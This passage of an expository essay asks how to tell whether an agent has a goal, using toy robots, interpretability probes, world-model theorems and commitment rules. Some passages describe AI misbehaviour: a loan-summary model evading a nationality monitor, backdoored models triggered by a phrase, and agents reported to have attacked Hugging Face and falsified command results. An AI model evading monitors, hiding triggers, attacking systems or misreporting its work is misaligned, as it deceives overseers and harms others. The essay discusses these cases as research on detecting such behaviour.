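2. Applying its planner to its reward function produces the agent's policy, so a short addition to the program gives a program for the policy.
3. Another short addition turns the policy into a pair, such as "1 for following this policy, 0 for anything else" with a planner that picks the highest reward.

The empty explanation in step 3 is therefore at most slightly longer than the simplest one. Reversing both the reward and the planner also takes very little extra code, so "seeks light competently" and "seeks darkness incompetently" are almost equally simple.

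The argument depends on the programming language, since someone could design one in which the sensible explanation takes one symbol and all others are enormous. Armstrong and Mindermann assume a reasonable language, in which these additions are short. They also conjecture that the sensible explanation of a human being is much longer than the empty ones, because it has to specify the size of every bias. For example, it would have to explain why irrelevant numbers seem to influence what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. This conjecture doesn't apply to the lamp robot, whose sensible explanation is short, but explanations that give the robot a goal or its opposite are still nearly equal in length.

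An assistant that tries to serve the agent's preferences could serve them badly if it guesses them wrongly. Armstrong and Mindermann cite an earlier result that, whatever such an assistant does, there is a reward function under which it falls short of the best outcome by at least half the largest possible shortfall.

People still judge one another's wishes and mistakes all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share assumptions about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. They call these "normative assumptions" and argue that observation alone cannot supply them. A machine's builder can supply some of them. If the builder says the robot should stop at the lamp, stopping one cell short is a fault relative to the design objective, but this doesn't show what the robot's own goal is.

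### A plan and a table can behave alike

Even if everyone agrees on the goal, behaviour may not show whether the agent represents it. *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior* compares two programs that play noughts and crosses identically. One uses the rules to search for the best move, and the other looks up each position in a table. If the rules change so that three in a row loses, the first still plays perfectly, while the second loses to almost anyone.

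This test works only because the table has no entries for the new rules. A table would pass if it had a second set of entries and an input indicating which rules apply. One commenter suggested that making the table involved goal-directed behaviour. The author agreed that some goal determined which of the possible moves were in the table, but replied that this goal need not be inside the program.

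Suppose a map robot on the nine cells reads the lamp's position, stores it as a target and plans a route. A table with one entry for each of the 81 combinations of robot and lamp positions can reproduce every move the map robot makes. Two bits are enough for "left", "right" or "stay", so the whole table fits into 21 bytes. The table robot needs to sense which cell the lamp is on, but it does not store that cell as a target or work out a route to it. The lamp robot also makes the same moves in all 81 situations, without sensing the lamp's position.

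A larger world makes the table harder to store. Add twenty switches to the wall, each either up or down. There are now

81 × 2²⁰ = 84,934,656

situations, or about 85 million, and the table needs about 21 megabytes. Suppose an odd number of raised switches reverses the robot's motor. The right command then depends on all twenty switches, so the table cannot leave any of them out. If a tester knows that the robot has only one megabyte of memory, it cannot contain the full table.

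It could still store about four million entries, or 4.7% of the total, and ignore the switches in all other situations. It would then be right about 58% of the time, because half the switch settings leave the motor alone and the robot should stay put when it is already at the lamp. Its chance of passing twenty random tests would be about 1 in 60,000. A tester can therefore reject this particular table after a short series of tests, although trying all 85 million situations at one per second would take more than two and a half years.

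But a robot with too little memory to store a table of actions may still act without planning. If the switches did nothing, the lamp robot could handle all 85 million situations by stepping toward the light. If each raised switch reverses the motor, the robot needs only one more rule, which is to swap "left" and "right" when the number of raised switches is odd. It can check this with a single bit that flips for each raised switch. A short rule can replace a huge table whenever the right actions follow a simple pattern, and the rule need not represent the goal.

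Researchers face the same difficulty when they try to build deception detectors for AI systems. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, distinguish conditioned deception, an instinctive or learned response, from deception that aims to change what someone believes. One of their examples is a dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet and then plays in the garden. The dog may be planning to mislead its owner, or it may have learned that whining opens the door. If it keeps whining when the owner is obviously sceptical, that suggests a learned response.

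Another example is a language model trained to summarise loan applications. Its training rewarded decisions that favoured certain nationalities, but a monitor penalised summaries that mentioned nationality. The model learned to describe the disfavoured applicants more critically, which the monitor did not penalise. It may plan to conceal the role of nationality, or it may have acquired a habit of writing critically about some nationalities. Smith and colleagues expect that it is a habit, because the model was trained on such a narrow task, but say that only further investigation could determine which explanation is right.

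They suggest putting a model into closely related situations that differ in what it has reason to believe. A tester could tell the loan model that nothing monitors its summaries. If the model then mentioned nationality openly, that would be some evidence of a plan, though a habit of writing differently whenever a prompt mentions a monitor would produce the same result. Each new situation rules out some of the simpler rules and leaves others. Smith and colleagues think that, in the worst case, there may be no definite answer to what a current language model believes and intends.

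### Tests are finite

A tester can cover every case in the lamp robot's world by trying all 81 combinations of cell and lamp, but has to rely on a sample in the world with switches. If a robot passes 300 situations drawn at random, the tester can be about 95% confident that it would fail in fewer than 1% of situations, because a robot that failed in 1% would pass all 300 with probability 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 0.05. This conclusion applies only to situations from the same source, so it doesn't cover a second lamp, a sloping floor or a worn wheel.

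Random samples also tend to miss rare exceptions. Suppose a robot walks toward the light except when the switches form one particular pattern, which makes it walk away. There are 1,048,576 patterns, so a tester who tries 1,000 of them at random has about a 0.1% chance of finding that one. Researchers have deliberately built language models with such exceptions. Smith and colleagues discuss models trained to behave badly only when a certain phrase appears. A tester who does not know the phrase may see only good behaviour.

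An agent's supposed goal can also fail to predict its behaviour in new conditions, as it did with the *Portia* spiders. *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior* gives the example of OpenAI Five, a program that learned to play a video game by playing against itself. An observer who knows how it learned can predict that it has never met certain tactics, such as standing still to become invisible, and will probably handle them badly. Someone who knows only that the program tries to win would expect it to cope.

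The best a tester can do from behaviour alone is to test the agent under the conditions in which it will work, limit the claim to those conditions and test again when they change. To extend the claim to other conditions, the tester needs a reason to think that whatever produced the observed behaviour will work the same way there.

### If an observer knew everything the agent would do

Two companion papers assume away the problem of finite testing. In the first, *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2024) imagine a theorist who knows how a system would respond to every possible sequence of inputs. They ask when the theorist can treat the system as if it were an agent, without deciding whether it really is one.

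The theorist's interpretation consists of an imagined environment that the system supposedly believes it is in and an event in that environment that counts as success. The system's goal is to make that event happen at least once. An interpretation is permissible if no other behaviour would give a higher chance of success than the system's own. The imagined environment can be very different from the real one. Inverse reinforcement learning usually takes the environment as given and looks for the reward, whereas here the theorist may vary both.

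This freedom allows several interpretations of the same system. The lamp robot behaves as if it wanted light, but also as if it wanted to charge its battery and believed that the charger is always under the lamp. If someone leaves the charger at cell 9 and moves the lamp to cell 1, the second interpretation still fits, because the robot's belief may be false. A tester can reject that interpretation by assuming that the robot knows where the charger is, but the robot's behaviour does not establish this.

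Any system without randomness also has an interpretation that fits it. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* constructs an environment that gives a 3/4 chance of success at every step as long as the behaviour matches the system's own. After the first departure, success is impossible. If there is no departure, the probability of having had no success after n steps is (1/4)ⁿ, which approaches zero, so eventual success is certain. A system that departs at the third step has a 1/64 chance of never succeeding. Only the original behaviour is therefore optimal.

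A system that acts randomly is in effect a mixture of deterministic systems, at least one of which does as well as the mixture. Random behaviour can be optimal, for instance if success is impossible whatever the system does, but it is never the only optimal behaviour. So in this framework, a goal can single out exactly those behaviours that involve no randomness, including those of a clockwork car and a chess program.

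Limited memory changes the result. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* adapts a puzzle about an absent-minded driver who has to leave a motorway at the second exit. All the exits look alike, and the driver cannot remember passing any. A driver who always makes the same choice fails, either by leaving at the first exit or by missing the second. If the driver continues with probability c at each exit, the chance of success is c(1 − c), which reaches its maximum of 1/4 at c = 1/2. Among drivers without memory, the one who in effect tosses a fair coin at each exit is therefore uniquely optimal.

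Several interpretations can still fit a system's behaviour even if the beliefs attributed to it must change sensibly over time. In one example, an agent gains nothing from succeeding more than once. It succeeds on its first step with probability 0.9 but cannot sense whether it has. Action A would then produce a second success if the first step succeeded, and action B would produce a first success if it failed. The agent should therefore choose B. An observer can explain this choice by saying that the agent believes it has not succeeded yet, or that it believes it has probably succeeded and that success can happen only once. McGregor and colleagues prove that, when memory and computation are unlimited, an observer can always attribute either kind of belief to an optimal agent.

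These results lead McGregor and colleagues to doubt that agents can in principle be distinguished from non-agents by behaviour, as Orseau and colleagues try to do with their agent-or-device probability. They put this cautiously, as a challenge that such methods need to overcome. Orseau and colleagues' calculation can still compare the descriptions the tester includes. But if the agent descriptions gave enough weight to "must do exactly this or fail", even a clockwork car would count as an agent.

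McGregor and colleagues also accept that their framework specifies which interpretations are consistent with behaviour but not which are useful. They doubt that the interpretation that fits everything would ever help explain a real agent, and they suspect that the difference between a consistent interpretation and a useful one may lie in the limits on what real agents can compute. Their framework also doesn't specify what a system thinks about. Someone may believe that a jar holds seven biscuits without believing that the square of the number of biscuits is 49, although both beliefs describe the same state of the jar. Attributing a goal to a system in their sense means claiming only that the system acts consistently with that goal.

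*Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (2022) instead starts from a model of the system's internal states. A POMDP is a decision problem in which the agent cannot observe everything relevant. An investigator can in principle check whether the system's states work as beliefs about what it cannot observe in a given POMDP, and whether its actions are optimal for the goal under those beliefs. This check can distinguish two systems that behave alike, but it requires knowing how the system changes from one internal state to the next.

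## Checking whether the goal is represented inside

An investigator who can open an agent can look for an internal state that stands for the goal. Three checks help to separate such a state from one that merely resembles it:

1. Can the investigator read the goal from the state?
2. If the investigator alters the state, does the agent pursue the altered goal?
3. Does the state persist when the target is absent?

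### The checks applied to the robots

Suppose the lamp and the charger are both at cell 9. The map robot reads the lamp's cell before it sets off, stores 9 and plans a route. The investigator can find that number in the robot's memory. Changing it to 4 sends the robot to cell 4 from any starting cell. If someone switches off the lamp after the robot has stored the number, the robot still walks to cell 9. The map robot passes all three checks.

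The lamp robot stores only three light readings. An investigator who knows the robot's position and how brightness falls with distance can calculate the lamp's cell from these readings, but the robot never makes that calculation. If the investigator raises the left reading, the robot steps left once, takes fresh readings and turns back. The investigator could steer it to cell 4 and keep it there by faking the readings at every step, but then the investigator, not the robot, would be keeping track of the target. When the lamp goes out, the readings drop to zero and the robot stops.

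The table robot passes the first check, because only the entry for cell 9 is "stay". It also passes the third, because its table doesn't change whatever happens to the lamp. But it fails the second. If the investigator changes the entry for cell 4 to "stay", a robot coming from the left stops there, but one that starts on cell 6 still walks to cell 9. Redirecting it from every cell takes six changes, and the investigator has to work out each new move. Anyone can redirect an agent by rewriting its whole policy, so an agent passes the second check only if it works out the moves itself after the investigator changes the goal.

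The 81-entry table, which also covers the lamp's position, shows why the third check is useful. The robot's lamp sensor reads 9, and a false reading of 4 sends the robot to cell 4 from anywhere. But the reading disappears when the lamp is gone, so it is a perception of the lamp, not a stored target. If the designer adds a memory that keeps the last reading, the robot passes all three checks while still looking up every move in the table, so an agent can represent a goal without planning.

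The third check is less decisive than the second. A designer could make the map robot erase its target whenever the lamp goes out. That robot would fail the check even though its stored target guides it while the lamp is on.

### Why reading a state is not enough

Information can be present in an agent without affecting what it does. Suppose the lamp robot also has a camera that records the lamp's cell in a log, but none of its rules use the log. An investigator can read the lamp's position from the log perfectly, but changing the log doesn't change what the robot does.

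A failed readout also proves little, because the investigator may be looking for the wrong format. A map robot on cell 3 might store "six steps right" instead of "cell 9". Nothing in its memory equals 9, but adding its position to the stored steps gives the target. The same kind of calculation worked on the lamp robot's readings, so readout alone can't distinguish the two robots, but altering the state can. If the investigator changes "six steps right" to "one step right", the map robot walks to cell 4 and stops.

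With a neural network, researchers usually attempt a readout by training a *probe*, a classifier that predicts some property from the network's activations. Here too, a probe may detect information that the network never uses. It may also miss information that is present because it is too simple or is applied to the wrong part of the network, as may have happened with Rajcic and Søgaard's classifiers.

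### A network that looks for cheese

Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, carried out the first two checks on a network with 3.5 million parameters. Other researchers had trained it to find cheese in mazes, always placing the cheese in the top-right 5 × 5 squares. When the cheese is elsewhere, the network sometimes goes to it and sometimes heads for the top-right corner.

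About halfway through the network, its activations form 128 grids, called channels. The researchers looked at these and found 11 whose high values follow the cheese around the maze. They then replaced the activations in those 11 channels with ones from a different maze. In 200 mazes, they checked the network's most likely move at the square where the routes to the cheese and the corner divide. That move changed in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, but in only 11% when it was in the same place.

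Mini and colleagues could also redirect the network by setting one of 32,768 activations to a high value. The network then often moved toward the matching part of the maze, even when the real cheese was elsewhere. But some places were hard to steer it to, and moving the cheese itself worked better than editing all 11 channels. The researchers infer that the network also tracks the cheese by other means.

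This is good evidence that the network represents the cheese's location and uses it. It doesn't address the third check, because the channels follow cheese that is in the network's input. The researchers also found channels for only one of the network's two goals. Heading for the corner may be an emergent goal, like the table robot's walk to cell 9, or the network may represent it in a form the researchers did not look for.

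### What a language model encodes about a grid

Arghal and colleagues had compared a language model's moves on text grids with the best possible moves. They then recorded the model's activations at layers 7, 15 and 23, just before it began to write out its reasoning and just after it finished. They trained a probe to use these activations and a square's coordinates to classify the square as agent, goal, wall or open floor. Applying the probe to every square produced what they call a cognitive map.

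Their main results come from layer 15, before the reasoning. A small neural network used as a probe classified about 70% of squares correctly, and 75.7% on 11 × 11 grids. A linear probe, which can only form weighted sums of the activations, classified 39.1% correctly on those grids. An investigator who tried only the linear probe might have concluded that the model had no map. A more powerful probe carries the opposite risk, because it may compute something that the model does not.

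The decoded maps were blurred. Depending on grid size, the probe labelled the true goal square correctly 83% to 99% of the time, but it often gave neighbouring squares the same label. The most likely goal square was on average less than two steps from the true one, even on 15 × 15 grids. Walls were harder to recover. After the model wrote its reasoning, the maps' accuracy fell from about 75% to 60%, perhaps because the model had shifted from representing the layout to selecting its next move.

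These maps show that the model encodes roughly where the goal square is, but not that reaching it is the model's goal. The prompt contains the whole grid, so a model with a different task might encode the same square.

The researchers therefore compared the model's moves with its decoded maps. If a model places the goal one square too far left, a move that is wrong on the real grid may be right on its own map. All figures are percentages:

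| Grid size | Moves that were best on the real grid | Moves that were best on the decoded map | Mistakes on the real grid that were best on the decoded map |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 × 7 | 97.3 | 90.1 | 48.3 |
| 9 × 9 | 95.2 | 88.2 | 42.4 |
| 11 × 11 | 84.1 | 77.3 | 74.2 |
| 13 × 13 | 79.4 | 78.5 | 64.5 |
| 15 × 15 | 78.7 | 78.5 | 60.1 |

On average, 82.5% of moves were best on the decoded map, and the map explained 57.9% of the mistakes. The share of mistakes it explained ranged from 88.4% on grids with few walls to 37.4% in mazes. Arghal and colleagues conclude that many failures come from an inaccurate picture of the grid rather than a lack of goal-directedness.

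That conclusion needs some caution, because even a wrong map will match some mistakes by luck. The real grid also explained most of the moves that looked wrong on the decoded map, from 86.6% on the smallest grids to 61.1% on the largest, so the probe seems to miss information that the model uses. Arghal and colleagues suggest that part of the problem is reducing a blurred map to one goal square and one agent square. When they allowed 3, 5 or 10 candidates for each, the decoded maps accounted for more moves than the real grid did. But allowing more candidates can also make any move more likely to count as best.

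They also looked for plans by training another decoder to predict up to ten future moves at once. After the reasoning, their best decoder predicted the next move correctly 66.5% of the time, compared with 41.5% before the reasoning and 25% for guessing. Longer plans were easier to decode before the reasoning, when the decoder got all of the first five moves right in 7.3% of cases, compared with about 0.1% for random guessing. Larger decoders were not consistently better, which suggests that the decoder was not solving the maze itself. Random guessing is a low baseline, though, because a route across a grid often repeats the same move.

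For the second check, the researchers ran the model on pairs of 7 × 7 grids that differed in the position of the agent or the goal, and copied activations from one run into the other. Copying a single layer never changed the move in 456 attempts. Copying all layers at once changed it, but only when done at the text describing the grid or at the last token (a unit of text) before the answer. In 144 control runs where the best move was the same on both grids, copying left the move unchanged.

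The successful copies are weak evidence of a stored goal, because copying every layer at the text of the grid is close to showing the model the other grid, and copying every layer just before the answer is close to copying the answer. The failures don't rule out a stored goal, because the model may spread it over many layers. Arghal and colleagues say that a causal link between the decoded states and the model's behaviour has not yet been established.

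The third check was not possible in this setup because the goal square was in view at every step. The researchers also tried grids where the model could see only squares near its path. GPT-OSS-20B walked into walls and backtracked. The more advanced GPT-5.1-Thinking also backtracked, and it moved toward known dead ends. The researchers left such grids for later work, along with other models and more realistic tasks.

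### An earlier attempt to detect goal-directedness inside a model

In 2024, Xu and Rivera extended their ratio, which compares two ways a policy could have arisen, to the activations of the language model LLaMA-2-7B. They reasoned that a reward given in only a few situations favours policies that look far ahead. To imitate such a reward, they trained one version of the model on maths problems using its error on a single random token in each text. They trained another version using its error on every token.

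A classifier then learned to tell the two versions apart from their activations. If it gives a probability *q* that a model had the sparse kind of training, the ratio is

G = *q* / (1 − *q*),

so a probability of 0.8 means odds of 4 to 1. The researchers tested the classifier on models trained with a different set of maths problems. It ranked them in the expected order, with one-token training first, ten-token training next and all-token training last.

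Xu and Rivera call these results preliminary and report some noise. Training on one token per text is also only loosely similar to pursuing a distant reward, so the classifier may have detected a difference in training that has little to do with goals. Even a perfect score would not identify a specific goal, so the investigator would not know what to alter in the second check.

### Why a model of the world is not a goal

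Nobody would need to open an agent if reliable success guaranteed that it represented its goal. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Goal-Directedness* offers a conjecture of this kind for agents that appear to have a goal from a narrow range of likely ones, perhaps only when the goals are complicated and the environments varied. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved a related result, but it concerns what an agent's behaviour reveals about its world. They assume the following:

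- The world has finitely many states, and the agent can get from any state to any other.
- The agent sees the complete state of the world and has at least two actions.
- The probability of each result of an action never changes.
- The agent takes a goal as an input and chooses its actions without randomness.
- For every goal with up to *n* stages, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

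A goal with two stages might be "reach cell 4, then cell 7". Goals can also offer alternatives, such as "do this sequence or that one". Let P be the probability that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state. Richens and colleagues prove that, for *n* greater than 1, an investigator can work out an estimate P̂ from the agent's choices alone, with an error of at most

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

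The proof uses goals that force the agent to bet on how often an action will work. Suppose that stepping right from cell 3 works with probability 0.8 and otherwise leaves the agent where it is. The agent can meet its goal in two ways. If it starts with action A, the step must then work at most *k* times in 100 attempts. If it starts with action B, the step must work more than *k* times. An optimal agent starts with B for every *k* up to 79 and with A from 80 onward. The investigator can therefore estimate the probability at about 0.8 from the agent's first action for each *k*, without watching it step from cell 3.

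If an agent can handle goals of up to 101 stages with δ = 0.1, the error in this case is at most about 0.06. Longer goals give better estimates, even for agents that often fail. Richens and colleagues prove that no such estimate is possible for agents that optimize only for the result of their next action.

They also tested the method in a random world with 20 states and five actions. The trained agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the last assumption, but the average error was still low and fell as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

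Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extends the theorem to agents that act randomly and to worlds that agents only partly observe. For random agents, δ must be below 1/2. The bets above show why. An agent that tosses a coin between A and B always has at least half the best possible chance of success, but an observer can learn nothing about the floor from its choices. Cifuentes also shows that the agent needs to be competent at far fewer goals than the original theorem assumed.

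None of this applies to the lamp robot, which always follows the same rule and cannot take a new goal as input. Brooks argued that robots can do without stored models because the world is its own best model. The theorem counts against his argument only for agents that can pursue many different goals over several steps.

Even for those agents, the investigator supplies the goals and works out how the world behaves, which is the reverse of inverse reinforcement learning, so the theorem does not reveal a goal. The 0.8 describes the floor at cell 3 and would be the same whether the agent was heading to cell 9 or cell 1. An agent of this kind does have a state that represents its current goal, the instruction it receives, but the theorem assumes this rather than proving it.

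Richens and colleagues prove only that the information is encoded in the agent's policy. They make no claim about how the agent uses it, so their proof doesn't show that the agent consults a model. An enormous table listing the right action for every goal and history would satisfy their assumptions without any planning.

### Written reasoning as evidence

Many language models write out their reasoning before they act, so the first check can be to read it. If a model on the nine cells writes "I need to reach cell 9" and then steps right, the goal appears in the text. But the model may have chosen the step in some other way and written a plausible reason for it.

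Written text is easy to alter, so an investigator can apply the second check directly by changing "cell 9" to "cell 4" and letting the model continue. If it heads for cell 4 from several starting cells, the written goal guides its behaviour. If it still goes to cell 9, something else is guiding it. For the third check, the investigator could remove the charger from the model's view and see whether it keeps returning to the goal it wrote down.

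The grid experiments give some evidence that reasoning affects action. Arghal and colleagues found the next move easier to decode after the reasoning than before it, and they note that the model has usually settled on its move by the time the reasoning ends. But the model might have leaned toward that move from the start, in which case the reasoning only made the choice easier to decode. On the partly hidden grids, the models wrote almost entirely about their next step and rarely about earlier ones. This fits their tendency to revisit places they had already been, but doesn't show that one caused the other.

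Investigators also rely on written reasoning after real incidents. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined for the evaluation organisation METR the OpenAI agents that attacked the company Hugging Face in July 2026. They concluded that the agents seemed mainly motivated by learning how their test's automated scorer worked. They used more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' unedited reasoning, but had to leave much of the analysis to other AI agents that were often unreliable. The agents under investigation had also falsified command results in about 7% of the transcripts, though they did not seem interested in manipulating their written reasoning.

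Reasoning that never mentions a goal is weak evidence that the model lacks one. A state can guide a model's actions without appearing in its text, just as a stored target guides the map robot, which produces no text.

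## Giving the agent a commitment rule as a subgoal

A customer usually cannot inspect the internals of an automated seller, and might learn little from them. But the customer only needs to know whether the parcel will arrive, not everything the seller aims at. A designer can therefore give the seller an explicit rule about deliveries and let customers observe whether it follows the rule.

A shop robot might follow the rule "once paid, deliver within two days". Its owner wants continued trade, and customers come back if their parcels arrive on time. The robot stores the rule and a list of paid orders with their due dates. It keeps no record of who came back, and it does not represent continued trade. Keeping the rule is a subgoal because it helps bring about continued trade.

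The robot represents the delivery as a goal. If an investigator changes the entry "parcel 12, due Thursday" to "parcel 12, due Saturday", the robot may deliver later. The investigator can't change continued trade in this way, because the robot has no entry for it. Continued trade is an emergent goal if the robot sustains it through disturbances such as blocked roads and late suppliers. As with the lamp robot, whether it does so depends on the surroundings. At a tourist stop where nobody buys twice, the robot delivers just as punctually but gets no further trade.

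Leaving out the reason for the rule helps when the shop is about to close. If a customer pays on the last day, a seller that delivers only to protect future trade has no reason to send the parcel. A customer who understood this wouldn't pay. The robot with the rule delivers anyway, because its rule doesn't depend on future trade. But the robot also keeps following the rule when it no longer helps. If customers come to prefer a lower price and a week's wait, someone else has to notice and rewrite the rule.

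### What the rule has to specify

The designer has to choose a trigger, a required result, a deadline and grounds for release.

The *trigger* is the event that puts the agent under the duty. "Once paid" could mean when the customer sends the money or when it reaches the seller's account. An event that both sides can see leaves less room for dispute. A trigger can also protect the agent. *Commitment Semantics for Sequential Decision Making Under Reward Uncertainty* (Durfee and Singh, 2015) gives the example of an agent that commits to providing a good only if it is paid first.

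The *required result* can be an action, such as sending the parcel, or a condition, such as the parcel being at the customer's door. The customer cares about the condition, but the robot fully controls only its own actions. Durfee and Singh argue that in an uncertain world an agent can promise a result only with some probability. They hold that the agent keeps its promise if it follows a policy that would achieve the result with at least that probability.

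In one of their examples, a robot opens a gate for a person by flicking a switch that works 70% of the time. Two tries open the gate with probability 1 − 0.3² = 0.91, and three with probability 1 − 0.3³ ≈ 0.97, so a robot that commits to a 95% chance must be ready to try three times. It keeps this commitment even if all three tries fail, but breaks it if it planned to stop after one, even if that try opens the gate. This standard doesn't penalize the robot for bad luck, but the person sees only whether the gate opens, not what the robot would have done next. A designer could instead make the tries themselves the required result, since a bystander can count them.

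The *deadline* determines when the agent has failed. Without one, a seller that hasn't delivered can always claim that it is about to. But a shorter deadline is not always better for the person waiting. Durfee and Singh compare promising an operator an analysis within two minutes, with probability 0.95, to promising it within one minute, with probability 0.5. The operator prepares to use the result if she gets the slower promise, but the faster one is worth less to her because she starts doing the analysis herself in case the agent fails.

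*Grounds for release* are the events that end the duty before the agent has met it. The person who benefits can usually release the agent, but others may be able to as well. *Agent-oriented programming* (Shoham, 1993) describes a welding robot, Calvin, that has promised to weld ten car bodies for Alfred. Brenda asks it to weld four more that day. Calvin refuses because six of Alfred's cars are still waiting, and Alfred refuses to release it. Brenda then turns to the plant's coordinating program, which orders Calvin to weld two of her cars first and then as many of Alfred's as time allows. Unless Calvin's rule mentions the program's authority, Alfred cannot tell a permitted override from a broken promise.

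### Persistent goals and three commitment strategies

Research on artificial agents often defines grounds for release by what the agent believes and wants. Cohen and Levesque (1990), in *Intention is Choice with Commitment*, specify how an agent is committed to a goal by stating when it can drop the goal. *Cohen and Levesque*, a 1994 overview, sets out their definition of a *persistent goal*. An agent has a persistent goal *p* if:

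- it has the goal that *p* eventually becomes true, and believes that *p* is not true now;
- it will not drop this goal before it believes either that *p* is true or that *p* never will be.

For the shop robot, *p* might be "the customer has parcel 12". A blocked road is no reason to give up if the robot believes another is open. Cohen and Levesque define an intention to act as a persistent goal that also requires the agent to believe it is about to do the action and then do it. If the parcel falls off the robot's tray at the right door, the customer has it, but the robot has not carried out an intention to deliver it.

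An agent can also hold an intention only as long as it has a certain background belief or another intention. *Persistence, Intention, and Commitment* (Cohen and Levesque, 1990) uses this idea for a preliminary account of commitments between agents. The shop robot could intend to deliver only while it believes that the customer still wants the parcel. The designer can't also make the intention depend on future trade if that goal is to stay emergent, because the robot would then need a state that stands for future trade.

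In *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture*, Rao and Georgeff (1991) define three strategies for keeping an intention. "BDI" stands for beliefs, desires and intentions, the three kinds of internal state they give an agent.

| Strategy | The agent keeps its intention until | If fire destroys the parcel | If a better-paid job turns up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blind | it believes it has succeeded | Keeps trying | Delivers |
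| Single-minded | it believes it has succeeded, or no longer believes success is possible | Gives up once it learns of the fire | Delivers |
| Open-minded | it believes it has succeeded, or success is no longer among its goals | Gives up once it learns of the fire | May drop the delivery |

The open-minded agent also gives up after the fire because agents in this theory can have only goals that they believe are achievable.

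Rao and Georgeff write each strategy as a formula. For single-minded commitment it is

INTEND(inevitable ◇p) → inevitable [ INTEND(inevitable ◇p) U ( BEL(p) ∨ ¬BEL(optional ◇p) ) ].

◇p means that *p* is eventually true, "inevitable" means in every possible future, "optional" means in at least one, and U means "until". BEL marks what the agent believes. Removing "∨ ¬BEL(optional ◇p)" gives blind commitment. Keeping it but changing its BEL to GOAL gives open-minded commitment.

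They also assume that no agent puts things off forever, so every agent eventually drops each of its intentions. A blindly committed agent can drop an intention only by coming to believe that it has succeeded, so they can prove that it will eventually believe this. But if fire destroys the parcel, the agent can satisfy both assumptions only by falsely believing that it has succeeded. To prove that the agent actually succeeds, they must add the assumption that its beliefs are true, which they admit is often hard for real agents to meet.

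A single-minded agent will eventually believe it has succeeded, provided it keeps believing until then that success is possible. Rao and Georgeff point out that the agent cannot control whether this condition holds. A shop robot with a faulty sensor may wrongly conclude that every road is closed and drop the order. The robot has followed its strategy correctly, but the customer has paid and received nothing.

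They also describe a mixed agent that is open-minded about ends but single-minded about means, so it can change its aim but does not reconsider a method it has chosen. A shop robot needs roughly the opposite, because customers want it to stay committed to the delivery but change its route when necessary.

### Rules that are too rigid or too easy to drop

A commitment rule that never releases the agent can make it spend more than the commitment is worth. Suppose delivering a parcel worth 20 normally costs 5, but a flood raises the cost to 200. The robot then spends 200 on the delivery, even though the customer would gladly have accepted a refund of 20. A better rule would require either delivery or a full refund within two days.

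Another option is to release the robot whenever delivery costs more than the price. But customers cannot see the seller's costs, so the seller could claim this release whenever it liked. A condition such as "if the council closes the bridge" is safer because anyone can check it.

Durfee and Singh warn that agents that drop commitments too readily make them useless for predicting what the agents will do. Their extreme example is an agent that promises to do its part unless a better goal comes along in the meantime. They note that logical theories usually let an agent drop its part of a shared goal on one of these grounds:

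- it believes that its part is unachievable;
- it believes that the shared goal is no longer worth pursuing;
- it believes that another agent has dropped its part.

Durfee and Singh point out that these grounds, though they sound reasonable, give the agent little guidance about what to do before one of them applies. If every available action might make success impossible, the agent cannot avoid that risk. It is also unclear whether an agent should be free to abandon a partner because it has found something slightly better to do.

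A shop robot could exploit the first ground without breaking the rule. It could accept so many other jobs that it has no time to deliver the parcel, and then truthfully report that delivery is impossible. The designer can prevent this by excluding obstacles that the robot created.

Durfee and Singh also discuss an approach by Sandholm and Lesser that lets an agent withdraw if it pays a penalty. If another job would earn the robot an extra 30, it will keep its promise when the penalty is 50 but not when it is 10. But the customer usually doesn't know how often an offer worth more than 50 comes along, so she can't work out from the penalty alone how likely she is to get the parcel.

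Their own approach settles in advance how the agent will respond to anything it may learn. In the gate example, there is a 10% chance at each step that a crowd gathers and makes staying at the switch worse for the robot. The robot first works out what it would do in each case, including whether it would stay. It then chooses a promise that takes all these responses into account, so it never gains by departing from its policy. This requires its model of the world to be right. The robot must also consider every possible result of its actions and every possible observation, so exact calculation is practical only for small problems.

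### Commitment rules in AGENT-0

The term "commitment rule" has a different meaning in AGENT-0, Shoham's simple programming language for agents, where it governs when an agent takes on a commitment. Each rule has a condition on incoming messages, a "mental condition" on the agent's current beliefs and commitments, and a list of actions to commit to, each paired with the agent to whom it will be owed. In one of Shoham's examples, an agent commits to any action requested by someone it believes is currently a friend.

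At regular intervals, the agent updates its beliefs, then its commitments, and then carries out the actions that are due. Before adding a commitment, it also checks that it can perform the action and has not committed to refraining from it.

For the shop robot, such a rule might be "if a customer requests delivery and you believe the customer has paid, commit to delivering". If the robot overlooks a payment, it makes no commitment but still follows the rule. If the rule were instead "once paid, deliver within two days", the robot would be at fault when the deadline passed. A customer can see the payment but not the robot's belief about it, so only the second rule lets the customer recognise a failure.

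AGENT-0's rules also don't control how an agent drops a commitment, because the language handles this the same way for every program. The agent drops a commitment if the other party cancels the request, or if its beliefs change so that it no longer counts as capable of the action. Shoham recommends that the agent then tell the other party at once, but the language doesn't enforce this.

Beliefs are easy to change in AGENT-0, because its agents believe whatever anyone tells them. Suppose the robot counts as capable of delivering only while it believes its van works. A rival could cancel all its deliveries by telling it the van has broken down. Shoham says agents will ultimately need a theory of authority to decide which information to believe.

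AGENT-0 agents can commit only to actions that they can carry out directly, not to results that require planning. A robot could therefore commit to "send the parcel at noon", but not to "get the parcel to the customer by Thursday" if it had to plan a route. *Modeling and programming with commitment rules in agent factory* (Collier and O'Hare, 2009) uses the term "commitment rules" in a later approach to agent programming. *Azorus* introduces a programming model based on commitments between agents, and finds that agent programming models still do not adequately support reasoning about commitments.

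### How selection can favour a rule without its reason

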